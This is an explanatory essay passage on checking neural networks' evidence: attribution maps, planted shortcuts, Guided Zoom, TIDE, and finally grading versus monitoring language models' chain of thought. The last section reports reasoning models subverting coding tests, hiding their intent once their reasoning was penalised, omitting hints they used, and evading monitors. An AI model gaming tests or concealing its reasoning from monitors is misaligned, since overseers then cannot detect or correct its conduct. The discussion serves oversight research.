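The network learns to tell the two birds apart by colour and classifies the training photographs correctly. The attribution map for a chat peaks on the red square, so the procedure cuts out a crop around the square and adds it to the pool under "chat". It then covers the square and looks for more evidence. If the network has learned only the colours, it can no longer recognise the chat, and no second crop enters the pool. The Evidence CNN, the second network that Guided Zoom trains on the pool, therefore learns to associate red with chats.

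When a new photograph shows a vireo with a red square, the network classifies it as "chat", the map peaks on the square, and the Evidence CNN gives the crop a high probability for "chat". The check confirms the wrong prediction regardless of the bird in the picture, because the Evidence CNN has never trained on a crop of a bird.

The result is less certain if the network also learned something about the birds. The crops found after erasing then show heads and throats, and the Evidence CNN learns those too. Suppose the Evidence CNN gives "chat" a probability of 0.95 when shown the red square, and gives the true species 0.8 when shown any part of the bird. The three crops for "chat" then score 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2, while those for "vireo" score 0.8 each. With Guided Zoom's weights, the check corrects the error only if the original network's lead for "chat" is below 0.34. The lead will often be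 larger than that if the shortcut never failed in training.

Admitting only correct decisions can make the pool more one-sided than the training data. If 950 of 1,000 photographs of chats have the red square and 50 have the blue one, a network that relies only on colour misclassifies those 50, and the procedure leaves them out. The colour then matches the species in every crop in the pool, compared with 95% of the training photographs. Long training weakens this effect, since a large network can memorise the exceptions.

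Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) come close to testing the deduction in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays from one age group and trained networks that relied on the tag to recognise that group. For each new X-ray, they ranked the training images by their estimated influence on the network's loss and measured how many of the top-ranked images shared its class. This is a kind of coherence, although it compares whole images instead of crops. On X-rays without the tag, a statistical test showed no difference in this measure between networks that relied on the tag and networks that did not. On X-rays with the tag, more tagged training images ranked at the top for networks that relied on it, and all tagged training images belong to one class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that such agreement might give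 "illusory confidence" in a network that uses a shortcut.

### Inspecting and cleaning the pool

The best reply is that a developer can look through the pool before using it. Checking Guided Zoom's pool of up to 18,000 bird crops would take up to ten hours at two seconds per crop. The crops already show what the map marked as evidence, so a developer would easily notice if every third chat crop on a page had a red square.

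Removing the bad crops helps, but it does not repair the original network. In the example, the Evidence CNN would be retrained without the squares. Its probabilities must still add up to one, so it might give the red square 0.5 for each species. The check would then correct the error whenever the original network's lead is below about 0.68, instead of 0.34. With a larger lead, the error would remain.

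Cleaning also requires someone to decide which evidence is bad. A red square is an easy case, but a reviewer who sees open water in the crops for "waterbird" has to know that water should not count. An annotator makes the same judgement when drawing a prior mask, so checking a prediction against a cleaned pool is partly a test of conformity. The advantage is that the reviewer only has to accept or reject crops, not draw outlines.

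A developer can also start from a suspicious prediction and trace it back to the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, do this in two steps. They first score how strongly a training image $x_i$ bears on a test image $x_j$:

$$S(x_i,x_j)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_i),\,\nabla_\theta L(x_j)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L$ is the direction in which moving the network's weights $\theta$ raises the loss on an image. A training step that lowers the loss on one image also lowers it on the other if their directions are similar, and raises it if they are opposed. The second step differentiates $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image, which gives an attribution map of that image that depends on the test image. For one training photograph of a person with a dog, the map marked the person when the test image showed a person, and the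 dog when the test image showed a dog.

To test the maps, Bacha and George paired 50 test images from CIFAR-10 with 20 influential images each. For each pair, they trained the network for one extra step on only some of the influential image's pixels, then measured the loss on the test image. Keeping the 20% of pixels that the map ranked highest lowered the loss by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. Training on the complete image lowered the loss by 0.22, so the top-ranked pixels account for only part of an image's influence.

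The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding a red square to training images of sheep, then fine-tuned a network to tell sheep from cows. On test images without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal in one of these misclassified images, which gave no hint of the problem. No map of that image could have marked the square, because the image didn't contain one. Training feature attribution exposed the shortcut. The most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the map of that image concentrated on the square. The map is the informative part, because the training sheep had squares anyway.

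Guided Zoom also has a problem when the shortcut is missing. The crop for "sheep" would show the animal's face, but the pool for "sheep" would hold mostly red squares, so the Evidence CNN would have learned little about sheep's faces.

In a second experiment, Bacha and George varied the share of training images of dogs that had a coloured patch, from none to all, and then tested the network on ships with the same patch. As the share grew, the network misclassified more of the patched ships, and more of the map's strongest pixels fell inside the patch. The network still recognised dogs without a patch until nearly all the training dogs had one, so testing on ordinary images would have given little sign of the shortcut.

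In both experiments the researchers knew which shortcut they had planted. A developer who does not know the shortcut still has to recognise it in the maps. Bacha and George also preferred their score partly for its plausibility, because it picks training images that make sense to people. When they used influence functions instead, the top images were often outliers.

### Missed shortcuts and false alarms

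A clean pool is of little use if the map marks parts of the image that the network did not use. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with three planted signals: the hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Their networks predicted bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis grade from knee X-rays, and breed from photographs of dogs. Each signal marked a single class. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it to images of other classes moved more than 85% of them into the marked class. They counted a network as sound only if that figure stayed below 10% for every signal and class. This standard does not depend on any explanation method.

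They tested four kinds of attribution map: the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one), and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using an index of visual similarity and consider 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives the range over the three datasets for the tag.

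| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network relying on the tag, tagged image; ideal map of the tag | 0.51–0.71 | 0.49–0.76 | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Sound network, tagged image; ideal map of the tag | 0.42–0.76 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Both networks, same untagged image | 0.32–0.42 | 0.33–0.41 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.64–0.75 |

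When the picture contained the tag, the maps marked it reasonably well for networks that relied on it, but almost as strongly for sound networks. On the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the tag slightly better for the sound network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it, and would then notice the shortcut only if the network's maps of those images looked wrong. The two networks' maps of ordinary images were very similar with guided backpropagation but only weakly similar with the other three methods. However, the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much, and a user normally has only one network to examine. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut, though they measured only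 similarity and did not count how many shortcuts a user would miss or how many false alarms a user would raise. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, because the maps did not reliably show it even when the researchers knew it was there.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them specifically, and it gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not detect the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for the two kinds of network were statistically indistinguishable.

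Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for classifiers that relied on a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or a ranking of influential training images. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who did know about possible shortcuts, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

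Adebayo and colleagues did not test contrastive excitation backprop, the method in Guided Zoom, so its error rates could differ. It passes a signal back through the network, and Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn to Rank* that methods of this kind are fast but can favour low-level features such as edges. A false alarm could do more damage in Guided Zoom than in a picture shown to a person. If a tag is correlated with one class in the training data and the map highlights it, crops of the tag enter the pool even if the original network ignores it. The Evidence CNN could then learn a shortcut that the original network had avoided.

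Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They first criticise the similarity scores because, in a toy example, maps of pure noise scored between 0.97 and 1.00, about the same as maps that marked the shortcut perfectly. They then replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and the classifier had to tell from one explanation which kind of network had produced it. They tested the classifier on 60 networks kept out of its training.

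With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of generated shapes and at least 98% of the time on another, where guessing would give 50%. On the second dataset it was just as accurate for images from unaffected classes that did not contain the signal. So the maps contain information about an unknown shortcut, but Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in them that a person could use.

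That information is much harder to use in practice. The researchers trained the classifier on networks they had already sorted by their reliance on the signal it had to detect, and a developer who does not know the signal cannot produce such examples. The classifier may also have succeeded on unrelated images because it detected a general trace of training on altered pictures. The Evidence CNN also processes crops automatically, but its training labels are species, so it is not trained to distinguish sound from unsound evidence.

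### Good evidence in a new setting

Even with a clean pool and a faithful map, evidence can be good without resembling anything in the pool. Bacha and George mention that networks trained on images where cows mostly stand on grass may mistake a cow in the desert for a camel, although any person can see the cow. Suppose a network classifies this image correctly because it relies on the cow's head, and gives "cow" 0.55 and "camel" 0.40. The crop around the head also contains some sand, but in the pool, sand surrounds camels' heads and grass surrounds cows' heads. With Guided Zoom's weights, the check would replace this well-supported correct answer with "camel" if the crops for "camel" scored on average just over 0.10 higher than those for "cow".

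Unfamiliar evidence does no harm if it lowers every candidate's score equally, because Guided Zoom only compares candidates. A cow in thick fog might match the pool poorly, but "cow" could still match it better than any other candidate. The desert is a problem because it is the usual setting of a rival class. A check that abstains whenever the resemblance falls below a fixed level has a different weakness, since it would also abstain on the cow in the fog.

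With correctly labelled images from the new setting, a developer can add crops from them to the pool and retrain the Evidence CNN without changing the original network. Without these images, low resemblance could mean either a mistake or a sound prediction from new evidence. The experiments with birds, dogs and aircraft barely test this problem, because the training and test photographs came from the same collections.

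### Judging evidence or looking closer

Guided Zoom's gains on a ResNet-101 could come from the second network and its close-ups instead of from judging evidence. The difference matters if the score is meant to measure how good the evidence is, but not if the only goal is more correct answers. Four controls would help to distinguish these explanations.

| Control | What it would show if accuracy stayed as high |
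|---|---|
| Take crops from random positions, in the pool and at test time | The attribution map contributes nothing |
| Average the Evidence CNN's probabilities for every candidate over all the crops | Matching each class with its own evidence contributes nothing |
| Add crops from misclassified training images to the pool | Restricting the pool to correct decisions contributes nothing |
| Average several ordinary ResNet-101s at equal cost | Neither close-ups nor evidence are needed |

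For the last control, equal computation could mean training two networks, as Guided Zoom does. It could also mean running about 15 passes through ordinary networks for each image, which is roughly what Guided Zoom needs for five candidates. Bargal and colleagues report none of these controls in the 2019 conference paper, and the abstracts of their workshop and journal versions do not mention any.

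Other work suggests that zooming in on part of an image can help by itself. In 2015, Cao and colleagues improved accuracy by feeding highlighted regions back into the same network, without a reference pool or a second network. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) studies zooming on large collections of photographs. With the best zoom for each image, several existing test sets were no longer a challenge for models such as CLIP, which train on images and text from the internet. In one set designed to test unusual poses, cluttered backgrounds were a major cause of errors. The researchers built a new benchmark from images that a large CLIP model still misclassified after 324 zoom attempts.

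This is an upper limit on what zooming can do. An image stays out of the benchmark if any of the 324 attempts gives the right answer, and choosing that attempt requires the label. Some attempts may also succeed by luck. A practical method has to choose the zoom without the label, and attribution maps could help with that even if comparing evidence with the pool adds nothing.

In the 2019 conference paper, Bargal and colleagues also applied the check to MA-CNN, which already attends to several parts of an object. Accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.7% on birds and from 89.9% to 90.7% on aircraft. These gains are smaller than the ResNet-101's, even as a share of each network's errors. The check removed about 18% of the ResNet-101's errors on birds but only 9% of MA-CNN's, and 13% and 8% on aircraft. This difference would be expected if close-ups account for part of the ResNet-101's improvement,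 since MA-CNN has less to gain from them. The remaining gain could come from comparing evidence or simply from adding a second network.

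## Using both, and whether a trained explanation can still serve as a check

A developer can also combine the two approaches by training a network to rely on good evidence and then checking that evidence at inference. *TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2024) does this for networks that learn from one style of image, such as photographs, and have to classify others, such as sketches. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a beak and feathers identify a bird in any style, while features of the whole image often change with the style or background. TIDE trains a network to locate such parts, which they call concepts. It then checks a new image by comparing the parts the network finds with averages from training. However, training has already shaped the maps that the check uses, so a clean map may be weaker evidence that the network has good reasons.

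### Concept masks without human annotators

TIDE needs a mask for every concept in every training image, and it produces them automatically. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a language model, for the most distinctive visual features of each class. It listed beak, feet and feathers for a bird, and whiskers, eyes and ears for a cat. The researchers had told it to list features of the object itself and leave out the surroundings, so the judgement that water should not count was theirs.

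Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then drew one picture per class from a prompt that named the concepts. The generator's attention layers link each word of the prompt to areas of the picture, so the areas linked to "whiskers" form a mask for the whiskers. The method transfers this mask to a real photograph of a cat by finding the pixels whose internal features in the generator are most similar to those of the drawn whiskers.

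Not every concept on the list is useful for classification. Agarwal and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier and measured how far its Grad-CAM map $S^c$ for class $c$ covered the mask $G^k$ of each concept $k$:

$$O = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min\big(S^c(i,j),\,G^k(i,j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j}G^k(i,j)} .$$

If the mask covers four cells with map values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the overlap is 0.5. TIDE kept the concepts whose average overlap across the class was above a threshold. This selection depends on the evidence the ordinary classifier used. If that classifier had recognised waterbirds by the water, its maps would overlap little with the beak, and TIDE might discard the beak as unimportant.

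### Aligning the maps and grouping the features

The network learns to predict both the class and the concepts, with a cross-entropy loss for each. Two further losses use the masks. The concept saliency alignment loss is a training penalty on the Grad-CAM map $S^k$ for each of the class's concepts $\mathcal{K}_c$:

$$L_{\text{CSA}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}_c|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal{K}_c}\big\|S^k-G^k\big\|_2^2 .$$

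It grows when the map for "beak" highlights something else, and also when it leaves part of the beak out.

The other loss, the local concept contrastive loss, concerns what the network computes at the right place. It starts by adding up the last convolutional layer's features inside the mask, which gives one vector $f^k$ for the concept. It then compares three such vectors. One comes from the original image, another ($f^k_+$) from an altered copy of the same image, and the last ($f^{k'}_-$) from a different concept in another image:

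$$L_{\text{LCC}} = \max\big(0,\; d(f^k,f^k_+) - d(f^k,f^{k'}_-) + 1\big).$$

Here $d$ is the straight-line distance. If an eye is 2 units from its altered copy and 2.5 units from a feather, the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero once the feather is at least one unit further from the eye than the altered copy is. The altered copies are blurred, have fewer colours, or show only edges, so the network has to represent an eye similarly in a photograph and in something close to a line drawing.

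### Concept signatures and the correction loop

After training, TIDE averages the vectors for each concept over all training images that contain it. This average $p^k$ is the concept's signature. For a new image there is no mask, so the network's own concept map takes its place in computing $f^k$. The check then measures the cosine distance

$$d(f^k,p^k) = 1-\frac{f^k\cdot p^k}{\|f^k\|\,\|p^k\|},$$

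which depends on the direction of the vectors but not on their length. With only two features, suppose the signature for "beak" is (4, 3). A test vector of (3, 4) has a distance of 0.04, and one of (0, 5) has a distance of 0.4. Agarwal and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so the first vector would pass and the second would trigger a correction, which works as follows:

1. The method hides the regions that supported the predicted class and classifies the remaining image.
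2. It computes new concept maps for the new class and compares their features with the signatures.
3. If they match, the new class becomes the answer. Otherwise the method hides more of the image and tries again, up to ten times.
4. If no round produces a match, it restores the original class.

In one example, the network misclassified a person as a guitar. The image contained no strings or knobs, so the maps for those concepts fell on the person's legs and the background, and the features did not match the signatures. After the method hid these regions, the network could classify the image from the face. But the loop can also hide good evidence, because a map for the wrong class may cover the part of the image that would have identified the right one. The published algorithm also accepts a new class more easily than it keeps the old one, since a single mismatched concept starts a correction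 and a single matching concept ends it.

Unlike Guided Zoom, TIDE can choose a class outside the original network's shortlist, and it does extra computation only when the check flags a prediction. Its references are also harder for a shortcut to contaminate. For example, a coloured square in the corner lies outside every concept mask, so it does not enter the signatures directly, although features deep in a network also contain some information about the surrounding area.

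However, a single average can be a poor reference when a concept has several appearances. If half the eyes in the training set gave the vector (1, 0) and the other half gave (0, 1), the signature would be (0.5, 0.5). Both kinds of eye would be 0.29 away from it, and the check would reject them all. The contrastive loss does not directly prevent this, because it pulls an eye towards an altered copy of itself, not towards other eyes.

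### Results on four benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one domain of each benchmark and tested it on the other three, then repeated this for every domain. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs that differ mainly in background and viewpoint. OfficeHome and DomainNet, like PACS, mix photographs with drawings or other artwork. The table gives average accuracy in percent, recalculated from the results for each training domain because several published averages contain small arithmetic errors.

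| Benchmark | Classes | Plain training | Best earlier method | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | 49.3 | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| VLCS | 5 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 77.8 |
| OfficeHome | 65 | 54.0 | 57.4 | 74.0 |
| DomainNet | 40 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 82.1 |

TIDE led by 9 to 17 points. The earlier methods mostly vary the style of the training images, which helps less when the background changes. When trained on Caltech101, one of the collections in VLCS, TIDE reached 70.1% on the other three, while the best earlier method reached 47.4%. But TIDE also learned from masks produced using GPT-3.5 and Stable Diffusion, which the other methods did not have.

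### How much the check adds

On PACS, Agarwal and colleagues added the parts of TIDE one at a time. The table shows the average accuracy across all four training domains and the accuracy when training only on photographs, both in percent.

| Version | All training domains | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 49.3 | 33.7 |
| Concept labels added | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Alignment loss added | 49.9 | 34.3 |
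| Contrastive loss added | 73.7 | 65.4 |
| Test-time correction added | 80.0 | 74.4 |

The alignment loss, the only training penalty in the strict sense, raised average accuracy by just 0.2 points. The contrastive loss raised it by 23.7 points and the test-time correction by another 6.4. Agarwal and colleagues keep the alignment loss because the correction needs maps that locate the concepts.

It is unclear how much of the contrastive loss's gain came from the masks. The loss also used the altered copies, and an edge-only copy of a photograph looks much like a sketch. Earlier methods that altered the training images gained less on PACS, so the copies alone probably don't explain the whole gain. A version with random masks, like the random cues that Shrestha and colleagues used, would have shown whether the location of the concepts mattered.

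This ablation appears to be the closest published comparison between training for better evidence and checking evidence at inference. It shows that a check can still improve a network already trained with masks, but not which approach is better alone, because the check cannot run on a network that has never learned the concepts. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to train one network with a penalty and add a check to another trained normally, using the same images and masks, then test both on images where the shortcut no longer works.

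Agarwal and colleagues also examined the correction in more detail for a network that had trained on photographs and had to classify sketches. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 82.3%. The check raised no alarm for 72.2% of the sketches, and the network was right on 93.8% of those. From these figures we can work out how the alarms relate to the original errors, as shares of all sketches:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
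|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 67.7% | 4.5% |
| Alarm | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The check therefore caught about 82% of the errors, and about a quarter of its alarms were for correct answers. The correction loop raised the network's accuracy on the sketches with an alarm from about 25% to 52.5%. A system that left those sketches to a person instead would have been 93.8% accurate on the rest. The researchers did not test whether rejecting the least confident predictions would have worked as well, a comparison that Nanda and colleagues made for machine-checkable concepts.

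### Errors that match the signatures

The supplement to *TIDE* contains examples of errors that the check missed. In one, the network classified a sketch of an elephant as a guitar. The lines on the trunk looked like strings and the dot-like eyes looked like knobs, so both concepts matched their signatures. The network also mistook a dog, a horse and a cartoon house with a face for people because it found eyes and lips.

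These maps were plausible, since the dog had eyes and the network found them. But the check only tests whether the highlighted parts resemble the predicted class's concepts, and "eyes" and "lips" do little to distinguish a person from other things with a face. It does not compare "person" with "dog" once the concepts for "person" have matched, or test how the parts fit together. A longer list of concepts might catch some of these errors, but it would also create more chances for false alarms.

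### Why a trained map is weaker evidence

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network has good reasons and sees that its maps avoid the shortcut. How much this should reassure the developer depends on how often networks with bad reasons produce equally clean maps:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{bad})} .$$

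"Good" and "bad" describe the network's reasons, and "clean" describes its maps. A training penalty rewards clean maps however the network produces them, so it can make clean maps common even among networks with bad reasons. The last fraction then moves towards one, and the map no longer distinguishes networks with good reasons from those with bad ones. This is the dependence problem, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

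| Training | Networks with good reasons | Clean maps, good reasons | Clean maps, bad reasons | Chance of good reasons after seeing a clean map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Penalty changes only the maps | 50% | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Penalty also improves the reasons | 80% | 98% | 90% | 81% |

In the last row, the penalty has worked, and the network is more likely to have good reasons than in the other two rows. But the clean map raises that chance only from 80% to 81%. The developer's confidence comes almost entirely from believing that the penalty improves networks' reasons, and the developer cannot confirm that from the map. A map that still highlights the shortcut remains a useful warning, because with these numbers it is five times as common among networks with bad reasons as among those with good ones.

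The second row resembles what happened when Ferreira and colleagues penalised last-layer attention. The dependence problem could affect TIDE in two ways, because the alignment loss shapes the maps that the check uses and the contrastive loss shapes the features that the check compares with the signatures.

Even so, TIDE's check caught most of the errors on sketches. One likely reason is that the alignment loss had fitted the maps only on photographs, so they can still go wrong in an unfamiliar style, and the check can detect this. The check is probably less reliable on new images that closely resemble the training images, because a network with bad reasons may have learned to produce clean maps for them. The alignment loss may also help the check, since a network never trained to locate a beak could produce maps too poor to compare with anything. Agarwal and colleagues did not run the correction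 without the alignment loss, so we don't know which effect is larger.

A check can also become part of training. *ProtoTTA* (2026) describes a method for networks that classify inputs by comparing them with prototypes, typical features learned in training. When images become corrupted or texts come from a new source, such a network may match the wrong prototypes. The method updates the network during use, treating the network's prediction as the label and strengthening the prototypes for that class. It updates only on inputs that closely resemble some prototype, and it can also require a confident prediction. This filter should exclude many doubtful cases, but a network can be confidently wrong about an input that closely matches a prototype, as in the example of the elephant with guitar strings. An update would then strengthen the prototypes behind the error, making the next check more likely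 to accept the same error.

### Keeping the check separate from training

One remedy is to check the evidence with a different attribution method, as Chen and colleagues did with maps they had kept out of the training loss. The new method should work in a different way, because two maps that use gradients from the same layer may improve together for the same superficial reason. For TIDE, a developer could cover the beak and measure how far the score for "bird" falls, which tests the network's response without using Grad-CAM.

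The separate map also becomes a less useful check if the developer keeps using it to choose between networks. Suppose a network that relies on bad evidence has a 30% chance of a clean result on the new map. If the developer trains ten such networks, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks clean is 97%. If the developer then keeps that network and cites its clean map as support, selection has brought back the dependence problem, even though the map was never in the loss. The developer needs at least one test that isn't used for any training decision.

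TIDE builds its signatures from the same images used to shape the features through the contrastive loss, so a training image may match its signature partly because the network has memorised it. A developer could instead set aside some images with masks, build the signatures from those, and set the alarm threshold on a further set of correct predictions, much as Papernot and McDaniel used separate labelled examples. The developer could then choose a threshold that gives, for example, a false alarm for 5% of correct predictions. However, the held-out images will not expose a shortcut if they contain the same one as the training images.

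The most direct remedy is to measure how many errors the check catches. Researchers can do this for wrong answers using the sketch results, but a network can also be right for bad reasons, and the table lists those cases as successes. To count them, researchers have to plant a shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and see how often the check flags networks that rely on it. They should measure this rate before and after training with a penalty. If it falls from 80% to 40%, the penalty has made the check less useful, even if it has also made bad reasons less common.

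### Grading or monitoring a language model's written reasoning

Developers of language models face a similar choice. Many of these models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can grade this text during training and reward reasoning that looks acceptable, or leave it ungraded and monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Evidence about the effects of this choice has to come from language models rather than the image experiments, because an attribution map is a calculation that researchers make about a network, whereas a chain of thought is text that the model generates and can use in its later steps.

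Written reasoning can also be unfaithful. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Other researchers have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them, so leaving it out does not always make the reasoning unfaithful.

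The clearest evidence about grading comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The models had been trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score on a task. Some learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by subverting the tests, and often wrote openly in their reasoning that they intended to. A second language model could read this reasoning and flag the cheating. When the researchers penalised reasoning that showed an intent to cheat, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. Direct pressure on the reasoning sometimes improved performance in the short run, but OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind. It suggested that a separate model could summarise the reasoning if users needed a cleaner version.

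Developers may break this recommendation by accidentally giving a grader the reasoning. This happened in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI investigated whether the mistake had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. The reviewer assessed the evidence that it had not and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

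In September 2026 OpenAI included its position in wider guidelines for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before they continue it. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. Training would then act on what a model does, leaving its reasoning as a separate source of evidence. These are recommendations for future practice and do not establish how OpenAI trained any particular model.

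Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI gives no cause for the decline there, so the decline is not evidence that anyone graded Astra's reasoning.

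The same overview reports that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it acts more as its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Because Astra is also less monitorable, the count of flags alone cannot separate better behaviour from weaker detection. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's violations and 40% of another's, the second model would receive half as many flags even if both committed the same number of violations. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, since Astra also did better in separate alignment evaluations, and monitorability may have fallen less in ordinary use than in tests designed to defeat the monitor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

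A model's design may also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra's reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in steps that people cannot read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

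Such a standard would need a way to measure how many problems a monitor finds. Measuring this is also the most direct remedy for trained attribution maps. OpenAI has published datasets and code so that other developers can test the monitorability of their models and track it over time. By November it was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These measurements have to cover the monitor as well as the model, because in a British government test, also described by Exame, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the full reasoning alongside the actions. In other studies, the reasoning helped.

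OpenAI has since proposed that AI companies agree on shared capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI's reason is that monitoring has become harder as its models have become more capable. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.
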